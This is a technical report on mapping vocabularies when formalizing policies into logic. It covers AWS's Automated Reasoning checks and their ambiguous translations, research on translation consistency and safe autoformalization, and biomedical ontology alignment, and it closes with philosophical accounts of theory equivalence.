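A TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS result holds up to two competing translations in its `options` field, each with its own premises, claims and confidence, but no verdict on the answer. Its `differenceScenarios` field gives up to two situations that show how the translations differ in meaning. These situations are counterexamples in this report's sense. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* lists four common causes of this result and a repair for each.

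| Cause | Example of the disagreement | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping variables | "2 years of service" becomes `tenureMonths = 24` or `monthsOfService = 24` | Merge the variables, write a fuller description and update the rules |
| Incomplete description | "2 years" becomes `tenureMonths = 2` or `tenureMonths = 24` | Add unit conversions, synonyms and other phrasings to the description |
| Inconsistent format | "5%" becomes `interestRate = 5` or `interestRate = 0.05` | Specify the format and how to convert to it |
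| Ambiguous input | "Can they take leave?" could be about any type of employee | Rewrite the test, or ask the user what they meant |

Lowering the confidence threshold also reduces the number of warnings, but AWS calls this a last resort because it lets more wrong translations through. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* lists variables with a negation in their names as another source of error. To say that timely reporting was feasible, a translator has to set `timelyReportingNotFeasible` to false, and models often miss one of the two negatives.

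Some counterexamples are easier to recognise as artifacts than others. For the overlapping variables, the solver could return an employee with 24 months in `tenureMonths` and 3 in `monthsOfService`, which is impossible if both variables mean length of service. For the unit error, it could return an employee with two months of service, which is possible, so someone would notice the mistake only by comparing the translation with what the user wrote.

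If all three models make the same translation mistake, the service gives no warning. Suppose the policy grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service, and all three models translate "2 years" as `tenureMonths = 2`. The confidence score is 1.0, but the solver can no longer prove that the employee is eligible, so the service does not approve a correct answer.

Background axioms catch some of these errors. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends rules that limit numbers to a sensible range, such as an interest rate between 0 and 1. A rate of 5 then contradicts the policy, and the service reports the premise as impossible. The limit doesn't help if a user writes "0.5%" and every model translates it as 0.5, which means 50%. No sensible limit on length of service would rule out two months either.

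### What does requiring agreement cost?

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA-logic, a dataset they built from existing questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under stated conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and altered correct answers to make most of the rest. Removing a necessary condition gave 56 incomplete answers, changing the answer or its conditions gave 112 wrong ones, and merging contradictory answers gave four impossible ones. Another 14 questions had no answer in the source text. They ran all 563 examples three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using policy models that no person had corrected.

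The main measure, soundness, is the share of all decisions that are not false approvals. Recall is the share of correct answers that the service approves.

| | All three translations agree | Two of three agree | One translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | 169 | 191 | 317 |
| Other answers approved, of 558 | 10 | 14 | 27 |
| Soundness | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Recall | 14.9% | 16.9% | 28.0% |

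Soundness looks high partly because of how the researchers define it. A checker that approved every answer would score 67%, and one that approved nothing would score 100%. Among the answers the service approved, about one in 18 was wrong with three agreeing translations, compared with one in 13 with a single translation. Requiring agreement makes an approval more trustworthy, but it eliminated 148 correct approvals along with 17 false ones.

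Most of the low recall has causes other than overlapping variables. The service failed to approve 814 of the 1,131 correct answers even with a single translation, when there was no other translation to disagree with. Requiring three translations to agree raised that number to 962. Only the additional 148 can be due to disagreement, and they include ambiguous questions and plain translation errors as well as competing variables. Requiring only two of the three to agree recovered just 22 of them, perhaps because a translation that differs from the other two still counts as an ambiguous finding.

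An and colleagues do not break down the 962 missed answers by cause, but the limitations they list include numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions in policies, as well as ambiguous pronouns and implied time limits. In another experiment, which used policies from six businesses, a language model revised each rejected answer using the service's feedback. After three rounds, the share of approved answers rose from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from answers that had left out a condition, which is a fault in the answer rather than the vocabulary.

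Revising the answer was much less effective when the translators disagreed. Within five rounds, 24.6% of the answers with ambiguous translations passed, compared with 68.8% of those with missing conditions. The researchers found that changing the policy model worked better than revising the answer in ambiguous cases, because the model could lack a variable or contain several with overlapping meanings. This is the paper's best evidence that vocabulary causes some of the failures, although it doesn't show how many.

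A case study of an airline's refund policy shows a different fault. The policy first states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The service formalized the general statement without the exceptions. As a result, one rule made a passenger denied boarding ineligible for a refund while another made the same passenger eligible, and the service reported the case as impossible. Both rules used the same variable, `isRefundEligible`, so mapping between terms would not have removed the contradiction.

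Several person-hours of correction raised the number of approved answers in this case from 11 to 20 out of 44 and removed both false approvals. More than half of the correct answers still failed to pass. Only about a third of the test cases were new to the people making the corrections, so these figures probably overstate how well the corrections worked.

These results look very different from the "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses that AWS announced in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). According to the later post on policy refinement, that figure is the rate of correct findings when the translation is unambiguous, so it excludes every case in which the translators disagree. On ConditionalQA-logic, where a missed approval counts as an error, accuracy was 42.4% with three agreeing translations.

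### What can a merge wrongly unite?

Embeddings measure how similar two texts are, but variables with similar descriptions can have different values. The park's model describes `feeAfterDiscount` as the fee after discounts "but before tax". A description of the fee after tax would use most of the same words, but the two amounts always differ by 10%.

The paper's example may contain this kind of confusion. In the solver's feedback, `finalAdmissionFee` is 38.125 for a visitor who uses credits and 35.75 for one who doesn't. The first amount is $37.50 less 25%, plus the $10 processing fee, so it excludes tax. The second is $37.50 less 40%, plus the $10 fee, with 10% tax added to the total. The variable seems to represent a fee before tax in one scenario and after tax in the other, though wrongly merging two variables is only one possible explanation.

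Some wrong merges can be detected because they make the rules contradict each other. Suppose a rule sets the fee after tax to 1.1 times the fee before tax. Merging the two fees into a single variable $x$ turns the rule into $x = 1.1x$, which is true only if $x$ is zero. That contradicts the $10 processing fee, so the rules no longer allow any visitor to have a discount. If no rule connects the two fees, the merge causes no contradiction, and the service can give wrong verdicts without a warning.

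AWS's repair for `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService` carries the same risk. The original descriptions are "How long the employee has worked in months" and "The employee's months of service". The merged description counts "complete months" for which the employee has been "continuously employed", but neither original mentions continuity. Someone who worked at the company for 20 months, left, and came back six months ago has 26 months of service in total but only six without a break. If the leave policy requires more than 12 months of total service, the checker can't prove a correct "yes" for this employee with the merged variable.

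After the merge, the translations no longer differ in which variable they use, because only one is left. A wrong merge would also remove the warning, so its disappearance is not evidence that the variables had the same meaning. For `debtToIncomeRatio` and `DTI`, another pair that AWS mentions, a merge is probably right, but it has to be checked against the definitions in the policy.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced in June that the service could repair ambiguous variables automatically. The service rewrites variable descriptions and can propose merging variables, and a person has to approve every change. The repair needs neither the policy's source document nor any tests, so it can propose a merge without consulting the text that would show whether the merge is correct.

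Reviewers see how a change affects their saved tests, and can then generate a fidelity report that scores how closely the model matches the source document. AWS warns that a drop in the report's accuracy score can mean a repair has moved the model away from the source. A more direct precaution would be to write a test in which the two variables have different values, such as the case of the rehired employee, before accepting their merge. If nobody can think of a realistic test, the merge is probably safe.

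Clustering can only merge variables or keep them separate, so it cannot handle a difference in granularity like the one in the message example. If *conf*, *pii* and *secret* were merged, the model would treat personal data and trade secrets as the same thing. If they stayed separate, a rule about confidential messages would not apply to either. Connecting them correctly requires a separate rule. AWS's best practices guide recommends intermediate variables that stand for a combination of conditions, but someone has to notice that one is missing.

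Types can cause a similar problem. A policy with one benefit for veterans and another for teachers might store both groups as values of a single variable, `customerType`. The model then cannot represent a customer who is both, so a divergence search would exclude the customers for whom two specifications might combine the benefits differently. AWS advises using separate true-or-false variables for groups that can overlap.

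The service's automatic quality report lists conflicting rules, unused variables, unused values and groups of rules that share no variables. Such groups can indicate that the service failed to merge two names for one concept. No warning directly covers the opposite error, merging two different concepts into one variable, though this may show up as a conflict between rules.

### Can training make translators more consistent?

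Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, used agreement between translations to train a smaller translator. For each training text, a large model such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote ten translations. A solver grouped the equivalent ones, and the researchers calculated how evenly the translations were spread over the groups, using entropy:

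$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of group $i$. If we estimate it by the group's share of the translations and use natural logarithms, a split of nine to one gives an entropy of 0.33, five to five gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. For texts with low entropy, the researchers took a translation from the largest group as the correct answer. For medium entropy, a language model chose between the two largest groups. For high entropy, they combined the leading translations or dropped the text. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on the results.

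On FOLIO, a collection of logic problems, the small model translated 44.1% of problems correctly at the first attempt after training, up from 15.6%. When trained without sorting by entropy, it reached 39.9%, so most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model and about four points came from the sorting. The trained model was also about four times as fast as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which matters because checking an answer with three translations takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

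These results don't show that training solves the problem of overlapping variables, because every FOLIO problem came with a list of predicates and the translators did not have to merge vocabularies. In a separate comparison, Hou and colleagues let the trained model write ten translations and picked one from the largest group. The chosen translation was correct for 25.9% of the problems, compared with 24.1% for a random choice. More capable models will probably make fewer translation errors, but even a perfect translator has no reason to prefer one of two variables with the same description. Training could teach several models to choose the same variable, which would remove the disagreement, but the duplicate would remain in the policy.

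Agreement is some evidence of correctness. In the experiments on Texas law, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate how far each rule's meaning had drifted in translation. The estimates were 1.4 to 2.5 times as high for rules whose two formalizations disagreed as for rules whose formalizations agreed.

Mistakes in translation do more harm when the formulas control what an AI system does. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service that AWS released as a preview in December. A language model drafts rules from materials such as security standards, operating procedures and logs of past actions, and the service blocks any agent action that violates the approved rules. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded actions it would have blocked. Because one set of rules combines documents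 by different authors, their terms also have to be matched.

Acar and Goldweber (2026) found in *Safe Autoformalization* that choosing the most common translation is risky for such rules. They call a formula for enforcement unsafe if it allows something that the original statement forbids. Majority voting picked an unsafe formula for five of 20 cloud security statements that experts assessed.

The alternative arranges the candidate formulas by strictness. For the statement that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated, the candidates range from accepting any valid credentials to requiring certificates on both sides plus a signed token for payments. The search starts with the strictest candidates that satisfy the statement and moves to a more permissive one only if a language model judges that the additional situations the new formula allows still satisfy the statement. If the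 model wrongly rejects a step, the result is stricter than necessary but still safe, so a violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts a step.

This method chose a safe formula in all 20 cases. Among 152 further statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, and there may be more because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged. The method also returns a formula for the situations that the candidates leave undecided, which someone can turn into a question for the policy's author. But the method still depends on matching terms. A solver can rank "certificates on both sides" as stricter than "any valid credentials" only if it is given the fact that a certificate is a credential.

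## Medical terminologies joined by mappings

An ontology describes the concepts in a domain in a form that a program can reason with. Much of it consists of statements such as "every certificate is a credential". The concepts are called classes, and a class works like a predicate because each thing either belongs to it or doesn't. A subclass statement, written $C \sqsubseteq D$, means that everything in $C$ is also in $D$. A disjointness statement means that two classes have no members in common. An equivalence mapping, $C \equiv D$, means that two classes from different ontologies have the same members, so it amounts to both $C \sqsubseteq D$ and $D \sqsubseteq C$. Researchers call the search for such mappings ontology alignment.

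Medicine has some of the largest ontologies. SNOMED CT covers clinical records, the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA) covers the human body, and the NCI Thesaurus, from the US National Cancer Institute, covers cancer research. Separate teams built them, so the muscle of the heart is "Myocardium" in NCI and "Cardiac Muscle Tissue" in FMA. If one patient's record describes an infarction using the NCI term and another's uses the FMA term, a program can't identify them as infarctions of the same muscle without a mapping between the terms. The UMLS Metathesaurus, which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, gives entries a concept identifier and treats entries from different sources with the same identifier as synonyms. Programs suggest matches by comparing names, and experts review them.

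In *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2011) worked out what follows from reading these synonyms as equivalence mappings. Their study compares no verdicts, because an ontology doesn't permit or forbid anything. In the notation of the solver test, the ontologies supply the background axioms $\Gamma$ and UMLS supplies the mapping $M$, but there is no $F_A$ or $F_B$. Their way of testing a mapping before anyone relies on it can still be used for specifications.

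### Two plausible mappings and a contradiction

Lymphokines are proteins that immune cells release to influence other cells, and some are also used as drugs. FMA, NCI and UMLS contain the following statements about them.

- FMA: *Lymphokine* is a subclass of *Protein*.
- NCI: *Therapeutic_Lymphokine* is a subclass of *Pharmacologic_Substance*, and *Pharmacologic_Substance* and *Protein* are disjoint.
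- UMLS: FMA's *Protein* is equivalent to NCI's *Protein*, and FMA's *Lymphokine* is equivalent to NCI's *Therapeutic_Lymphokine*.

Suppose something belongs to FMA's *Lymphokine*. It is a protein in FMA, so the protein mapping makes it a protein in NCI too. The lymphokine mapping makes it a therapeutic lymphokine, and therefore a pharmacologic substance. But in NCI nothing is both a protein and a pharmacologic substance, so FMA's *Lymphokine* cannot have any members. Logicians call such a class unsatisfiable.

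Weakening the protein mapping removes the contradiction. If every NCI protein is an FMA protein but not the other way round, a lymphokine can be an FMA protein and a drug without being an NCI protein. The lymphokine mapping also looks wrong, because a drug is narrower than a lymphokine in general, but weakening it to "every therapeutic lymphokine is a lymphokine" doesn't help. Therapeutic lymphokines would still be FMA proteins and therefore NCI proteins, which can't be drugs. NCI seems to use "Protein" only for proteins that it doesn't already classify as drugs, so the protein mapping is too strong even though the two names are identical.

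An impossible class can hide a real disagreement from a divergence search. Suppose two hospitals' rules disagree about whether an AI assistant may recommend a therapeutic lymphokine. Under the two UMLS mappings no such drug can exist, so the search cannot return the case. Running the solver on $M \wedge \Gamma$ alone detects a contradiction but not this fault, because a world without lymphokines satisfies every statement and the solver returns SAT. To find the fault, someone has to use the solver to check each term separately, in this case whether anything can be a lymphokine.

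### Consistency, conservativity and locality

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues propose three checks on a mapping. One of these, the consistency principle, requires that the merged ontology contain no contradictions and that every class can still have members. Many researchers call only the first requirement consistency and call the second coherence.

In *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, Rovai (2026) joined two ontologies for British government data, the Information Exchange Standard (IES) and the Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM), by turning 13 hand-made matches into equivalences. The result was consistent, but 100 classes that could have members before, including *Witness* and *Accused*, no longer could. Rovai traces all 100 to a single match with HQDM's class *participant*. That class already could not have members in HQDM alone, nor could 38 of HQDM's other 228 classes, and any class placed below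 such a class cannot have members either. It is therefore worth testing each source alone before blaming the mapping.

Under the conservativity principle, a mapping should not create new relations between the terms of a single source. FMA has separate classes *Joint* and *Set_of_joints*, neither of which is a subclass of the other. UMLS maps both to SNOMED CT's *Joint_structure*. Together, these mappings imply that the two FMA classes are equivalent, and therefore that every joint is a set of joints. No class becomes impossible, so a consistency check finds nothing wrong.

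The same error can occur in the message example from the first section. Suppose someone notices that confidential messages include personal data and trade secrets, and writes both *conf = pii* and *conf = secret*. These equations imply *pii = secret*, although B's author kept the two apart. With *appr = signoff* added, only eight of the 64 combinations remain, and none is a counterexample. The search would report that the specifications agree, although it never considered messages that contain personal data but no trade secrets. A conservativity check would catch this, because *pii = secret* is a new relation inside B's vocabulary.

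Checking conservativity in general takes a huge amount of computation, but UMLS contains only equivalences between single classes. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues show that checking one source and the mapping then only requires testing whether the mapping links two classes of that source to the same class in the other when the source doesn't already treat them as equivalent.

The third principle, locality, is that if two classes really match, most of the classes related to one should be mapped to classes related to the other. Each mapping therefore gets a confidence value, roughly the share of related classes that are mapped this way. A low value may mean that the mapping is wrong, that other mappings are missing, or that the sources define the concept differently.

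Locality is mainly useful for choosing between mappings that conflict. UMLS links both *Upper_Extremity* and *Arm* in NCI to both *Upper_limb* and *Arm* in FMA. Keeping more than two of these four mappings violates conservativity. The mapping from *Upper_Extremity* to *Arm* had a confidence of 0.06, and the one from *Arm* to *Upper_limb* had 0.30. Removing these two resolves all the conflicts while losing the least total confidence. It leaves *Upper_Extremity* matched with *Upper_limb* and *Arm* with *Arm*, which a doctor would probably choose.

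### How the UMLS mappings fared

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues applied the checks to the 2009 version of UMLS. In each of the three ontologies by itself, every class could have members.

| | FMA and NCI | FMA and SNOMED CT | SNOMED CT and NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mappings tested | 3,024 | 9,072 | 19,622 |
| Impossible classes before repair | 5,015 | 16,764 | 76,025 |
| Mappings removed automatically | 570 (19%) | 4,077 (45%) | 13,358 (68%) |
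| Impossible classes left | 2 | 44 | 0 |

The paper gives the last percentage as 63%, but its counts, including the 6,264 mappings it kept, give 68%. Elsewhere it mentions more than 15,000 impossible classes for FMA and NCI, without explaining why this differs from 5,015.

A single wrong mapping near the top of a hierarchy can make thousands of classes below it impossible, so 76,025 impossible classes could result from far fewer wrong mappings.

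A full logical analysis of FMA and NCI with their mappings took almost 70 hours, too long for repeated testing. The researchers instead searched for the pattern in the lymphokine example, where two mappings link a class and its subclass in one source to disjoint classes in the other. Every such pair of mappings makes a class impossible, but the search misses contradictions that follow other patterns. It found 300 pairs for FMA and NCI, 14,959 for FMA and SNOMED CT, and 34,628 for SNOMED CT and NCI. A program then removed at least one mapping from each pair, keeping the total confidence of the removed mappings as low as possible.

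Duplicate entries can inflate the share of mappings removed, so some of the deletions don't indicate a mistake about meaning. NCI has two entries for joints, *Joint* and *Articulation*, and FMA has *Joint* and *Set_of_joints*. UMLS gives all four the same identifier, which produces four mappings, but the conservativity check allows at most two.

The problem also occurs outside UMLS. *Towards annotating potential incoherences in BioPortal mappings* (Faria, Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues) examines mappings between 19 pairs of ontologies in BioPortal, a public repository of biomedical ontologies. It reports logical errors in 11 pairs. These errors involved an average of 22% of the mappings between each pair.

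### Wrong mappings that pass every check

A mapping that links each class to at most one partner always passes the simple conservativity check, because no two classes of a source ever share a partner. For example, a mapping containing only a statement that equates FMA's heart with NCI's kidney would pass. Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini use a stricter version in *Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings*, which prohibits any new subclass relation between named classes of either source. When applied after merging both ontologies, this version catches more errors because it also accounts for what the other source implies.

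One error it catches involves the word "event". In IES, an event lasts for some time and has participants, so its proper counterpart in HQDM is *activity*. HQDM's *event* is the instant at which something begins or ends. The matching program LogMap nevertheless equated the two "event" classes. Rovai found that LogMap's mappings would make every HQDM activity an instant, adding a subclass relation that HQDM did not have.

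But the stricter check works only if the sources contain statements that the wrong mapping disturbs. Imagine two small ontologies, each of which states only that arms and legs are limbs and that nothing is both an arm and a leg. Map "limb" to "limb", but map each ontology's arm to the other's leg. No class becomes impossible and no new subclass relation appears. Even the locality check passes, because every class has a partner. A divergence search with this mapping would treat a ban on operating on the left arm as equivalent to a ban on operating on the left leg. Logic cannot detect the swap because arms and legs play the same part in both theories. (The next section takes up how often logic leaves such a choice open.)

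Something similar happened when Rovai gave LogMap's repair program ten expert mappings between classes, each stated as an equivalence. The program kept only one direction of each. Its output passed both the coherence check and the strict conservativity check, although it included the statement that every HQDM individual is an IES entity. HQDM counts activities as individuals, so this statement makes them entities, whereas IES keeps events and entities in separate branches. But IES doesn't declare any of its 511 classes disjoint, so an event can be an entity without formal contradiction.

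Specifications usually contain even fewer facts for these checks to use, because a policy lists what people may and may not do and rarely includes facts such as "no invoice is a contract". In the message example, the broad mapping *conf = (pii or secret)* and the narrow mapping *conf = secret* both pass, because under either one every term can still apply to some message and no relation is created among A's terms or among B's. Wrongly merged variables in AWS's policy checker can go unnoticed in the same way.

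Classified examples can make up for missing background axioms. Suppose A's author has marked as confidential a message that contains a customer's address and no trade secrets. A solver can then check whether the mapping allows *conf* and *pii* to be true while *secret* is false. The narrow mapping doesn't, so the example refutes it. The broad mapping does, though this doesn't prove it right. A few examples chosen to separate similar terms will probably reveal more overly strong mappings than a consistency check on a policy with few background axioms.

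### When repair removes a real disagreement

Correct mappings can produce contradictions when the sources themselves disagree, but automatic repair assumes that a wrong mapping is at fault. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues give the example of the visceral pleura, the membrane that covers the lungs. UMLS correctly matches the NCI and FMA classes for the visceral pleura, the lung and the thoracic cavity. In NCI, the visceral pleura lies in a lung, but it is also pleural tissue, which can lie only in the thoracic cavity, so that lung must also be a thoracic cavity. In FMA, a lung is a material thing and a thoracic cavity is an immaterial space, and nothing can be both. Combined, the two sources therefore imply that no visceral pleura can exist.

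Deleting either the lung mapping or the thoracic cavity mapping would remove the contradiction but also break a correct link. The two ontologies differ on what a thoracic cavity is, or at least on what it means to be located in one. A reader of the repaired version would see two compatible ontologies and no sign of this difference.

The researchers anticipated this problem. Their automatic step left the pleura case alone, and a separate tool then offered a human expert various repairs, including a change to the NCI statement about pleural tissue. But the automatic step had already removed 18,005 of the 31,718 mappings, and nobody checked how many of those were correct. The researchers call the procedure "rather aggressive" and planned to ask medical experts about its accuracy. Expert reviewers had approved the UMLS process that produced these mappings, so it seems unlikely that more than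 half were mistakes, even allowing for duplicates. The objection therefore seems sound for this study. The repair made the merged ontologies usable, but the number of deletions is weak evidence of how many mappings were wrong.

Deleting a correct mapping causes a second problem for a divergence search. As the first section explained, removing a statement from $M$ can only add possible situations. If someone deletes the mapping between the two words for lung, the search will no longer show the disagreement about the cavity and will instead return many artifacts, in which a patient has a lung in one vocabulary and none in the other.

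Rovai instead tries to weaken a mapping before discarding it. His program starts with one direction of each mapping, such as "every IES entity is an HQDM individual". If this creates an impossible class or a new relation inside a source, the program replaces the target with a broader class and tries again. Once it has a safe set of statements, it tries to add the reverse directions. Where a reverse direction fails, it keeps the one-way statement and records an unwanted consequence as the reason.

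Of the ten pairs of classes, five became full equivalences, four remained one-way and one was mapped to a broader class. For IES's *Entity* and HQDM's *individual*, adding the reverse mapping would have created 104 new subclass relations inside IES, including one that would have made every arrest an entity. The maintainers of both ontologies can see from the record where their concepts differ, which they could not have done if the mapping had been deleted.

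Weakening cannot repair a mapping with the wrong target. In a test with a third ontology, Basic Formal Ontology, Rovai first mapped IES's *Entity* to "material entity". Combined with the other mappings, this made 101 IES classes impossible, and weakening it to a one-way statement still left 100. Mapping *Entity* to "history", a class for everything that happens to a material thing, left none. Rovai had to supply this target himself because the program searches only broader versions of the class it starts with. On its own, the bad mapping caused no impossible classes, so checking mappings one at a time is not enough.

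Publishing the mapping before and after repair also preserves the disagreement. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI, 2026) released repaired and unrepaired versions of each set of reference mappings for a new set of tests on defence and security ontologies.

### How well do automatic matchers work?

OAEI has compared matching programs on common tasks since 2004. Most tasks use the F-measure, which combines precision, the share of proposed mappings that are in a reference list, with recall, the share of the reference list that the program found:

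$$F = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 programs. In the task of matching mouse anatomy to human anatomy, pairing only identical names scored 0.766, while the best program, Matcha, scored 0.941. Agent-OM, for which Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025) used commercial language models, came second with 0.920. LogMapLLM, which adds a language model to LogMap, scored 0.899, compared with 0.881 for LogMap alone.

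The medical ontologies in the UMLS study proved harder. The table gives F-measures for programs that received no example mappings to learn from.

| Task | LogMap | LogMapLLM | Agent-OM | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT and FMA, body parts | 0.651 | 0.682 | no result | 0.790 (BERTMap) |
| SNOMED CT and NCI, drugs | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.446 | 0.760 (LogMapLLM) |
| SNOMED CT and NCI, tumours | 0.736 | 0.782 | 0.211 | 0.782 (LogMapLLM) |

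On these three tasks and two others about diseases, adding a language model to LogMap raised its score by 0.015 to 0.046. LogMapLLM uses the model as an oracle that judges only the matcher's uncertain mappings. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) describes this approach. Agent-OM relies much more heavily on language models, and its results varied far more between tasks.

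The reference lists for the tasks in the table come from UMLS, so the scores measure agreement with UMLS rather than correctness. *Performance assessment of ontology matching systems for FAIR data* compares UMLS with BioPortal as sources of reference mappings. For NCI and SNOMED CT, UMLS had 19,309 mappings and BioPortal had 16,290, with 10,195 appearing in both. The F-measure between the two lists is 0.57, which would be an unimpressive score for a matching program. This is the same quantity as the Sørensen–Dice coefficient in the copyright experiment.

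High scores also don't guarantee that the mappings make sense together. On 21 pairs of ontologies about academic conferences, Agent-OM and LogMap had similar F-measures of 0.61 and 0.64. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues counted 136 consistency violations and 101 conservativity violations in Agent-OM's mappings. LogMap, which checks its mappings logically, had 0 and 21. Anyone who uses a language model to match terms should therefore run a solver or reasoner on the result.

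Differences in granularity remain the greatest weakness. In 2025, OAEI introduced tasks that required programs to recognise broader, narrower and overlapping classes as well as equivalent ones. The best average F-measure over ten datasets was 0.19, and on industrial product catalogues it was 0.09. In one pair of catalogues, 329 pairs of classes were equivalent and 55,573 only overlapped. None of the five programs tested relied on a large language model, so the results don't show how well such models would do.

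A mapping like *conf = (pii or secret)* is harder still, because it equates one term with a combination of others. OAEI calls such mappings complex correspondences. Only Matcha searched for them in the main set of conference ontologies, and none of its proposals were correct.

*AgentMap* (2026) uses language-model agents to look for both equivalent and narrower classes. It had the best results of the programs compared on all four benchmarks for equivalence alone, and replacing Qwen2.5-32B with GPT-4.1-mini improved its results only slightly. More capable models now exist and may do better on difficult pairs, such as the false friend "event". Rovai asked two versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of them trained further on IES, to choose the right partner for 12 classes. One version got six right and the other seven, and both wrongly chose HQDM's *event*. Twelve questions are too few to rank models,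 but a person might also accept that mapping without reading the definitions.

An adviser who is often wrong can make a mapping worse. OAEI simulates this by letting programs question an artificial user with a fixed error rate. On the conference ontologies, the program ALIN scored 0.665 without help and 0.790 with a user who made no errors. Its score was 0.708 at an error rate of 10% and 0.635 at 20%, which is lower than its score without help. LogMap asked 82 questions, compared with ALIN's 187. It gained less from perfect answers, rising from 0.686 to 0.723, but still scored 0.680 at an error rate of 30%.

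## Logical theories that differ only in their words

Exchanging the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory of physics produces a text that contradicts the original as written, because it contains claims about "electrons" that are negated in the original. The philosopher W. V. Quine used this example in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), and Adeel (2015) quotes the passage in *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination*. Quine held, as an ordinary reader would, that the two texts express the same theory in different words. A perverse reader could still insist that "molecule" means the same thing in both texts and that they make conflicting claims about how molecules behave. Quine assumed that neither word is essential to any report of an observation, so no experiment can prove this reader wrong.

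A divergence search that matches terms by spelling would report a contradiction between the two texts. Quine reconciled them with a reconstrual, which replaces each predicate with a formula with the same number of variables. Here it replaces "*x* is an electron" with "*x* is a molecule" and vice versa. He proposed that two texts express the same theory if they imply the same observations and some reconstrual makes one logically equivalent to the other.

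Quine later considered a cruder method, which he credits to the philosopher Donald Davidson in *Pursuit of Truth*. Whenever two theories disagree about a sentence, the method respells a disputed word in one of them and treats it as a separate term. This removes any contradiction, but it doesn't help with comparing specifications. A divergence search checks whether two specifications always give the same verdict, which is a stricter condition than compatibility. Separating their terms therefore adds counterexamples, as in the message example, where the search without a mapping returned 14.

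### Defining one vocabulary in another

The philosopher Clark Glymour proposed a stricter test than Quine's, called definitional equivalence, which logicians already used. Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence* (2016), compare the two tests. An explicit definition of a new predicate $p$ is a sentence of the form

$$\forall x\,(p(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x))$$

where $\varphi$ uses only the old vocabulary. A definitional extension is a theory plus one explicit definition for each new term. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if adding definitions of the other's terms to each of them can produce two logically equivalent theories.

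For example, suppose two companies each ban messages from inside the company to outside. The first describes a message with *senderIn* and *recipientIn*, which mean that the sender or the recipient is inside the company. The second uses *staff*, which means that the sender is inside, and *crosses*, which means that exactly one of the two people is. The first bans messages with *senderIn* and not *recipientIn*, and the second bans those with *staff* and *crosses*. Each vocabulary can define the other:

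$$staff \leftrightarrow senderIn \qquad crosses \leftrightarrow (senderIn \oplus recipientIn)$$

$$senderIn \leftrightarrow staff \qquad recipientIn \leftrightarrow (staff \oplus crosses)$$

With these definitions added, the two rules are logically equivalent, though one-to-one matching of terms would miss this.

Two vocabularies can't always be defined in terms of each other. *A theory satisfying a strong version of Tennenbaum's theorem* (2023) gives the example of arithmetic on the integers. Addition can be defined from subtraction, since $x + y = x - ((x - x) - y)$, and subtraction can be defined from addition, but neither addition nor multiplication can be defined from the other.

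Explicit definitions are comparatively safe bridge axioms because a definitional extension is conservative, meaning that it implies nothing new in the old vocabulary. If a mapping gives exactly one definition, in B's terms, for each of A's terms that B lacks, it cannot rule out any of B's situations. The faulty mapping in the previous section, *conf = pii* together with *conf = secret*, broke this rule by defining one term twice. A single definition can still be wrong, however, since the broad and narrow readings of "confidential" both have the right form.

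Barrett and Halvorson argue that Quine's test is too liberal because it needs a translation in only one direction. Suppose one specification requires an assistant to encrypt and log every transfer, and another requires only encryption. Replacing "encrypt" with "encrypt and log" turns the second into the first, although the second leaves logging optional. They therefore require intertranslatability, which means that there are translations in both directions and that translating any formula there and back gives a formula equivalent to the original. However, their formal version of Quine's test leaves out his requirement that the theories imply the same observations. Someone who saw a permitted transfer without a log entry could tell these two specifications apart.

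If two theories share no terms, they are intertranslatable exactly when they are definitionally equivalent. Theories that share terms can be intertranslatable without being definitionally equivalent. Suppose that in one theory exactly one thing exists and it is *p*, while in another exactly one thing exists and it is not *p*. Replacing *p* with "not *p*" translates each theory into the other, but they contradict each other, so they cannot have the common definitional extension that definitional equivalence requires.

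Lefever and Székely (2018), in *On Generalization of Definitional Equivalence to Languages with Non-Disjoint Signatures*, add a third theory, in which the one thing is *q*. This theory has a common extension with the first if *q* means *p*, and with the second if *q* means "not *p*". The first and second have no common extension with each other, so the relation is not transitive. Lefever and Székely fix this by renaming terms so that the theories share none before they are compared. All three theories then count as equivalent.

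Suppose three teams write specifications for an assistant. The first requires it to disclose a fact, the second forbids it to disclose the fact, and the third requires it to "report" the fact. If one person maps "report" to "disclose" and another maps it to "not disclose", the third specification matches the first under one mapping and the second under the other, even though the first two contradict each other. Findings that specifications agree can be combined only if the mappings behind them are compatible.

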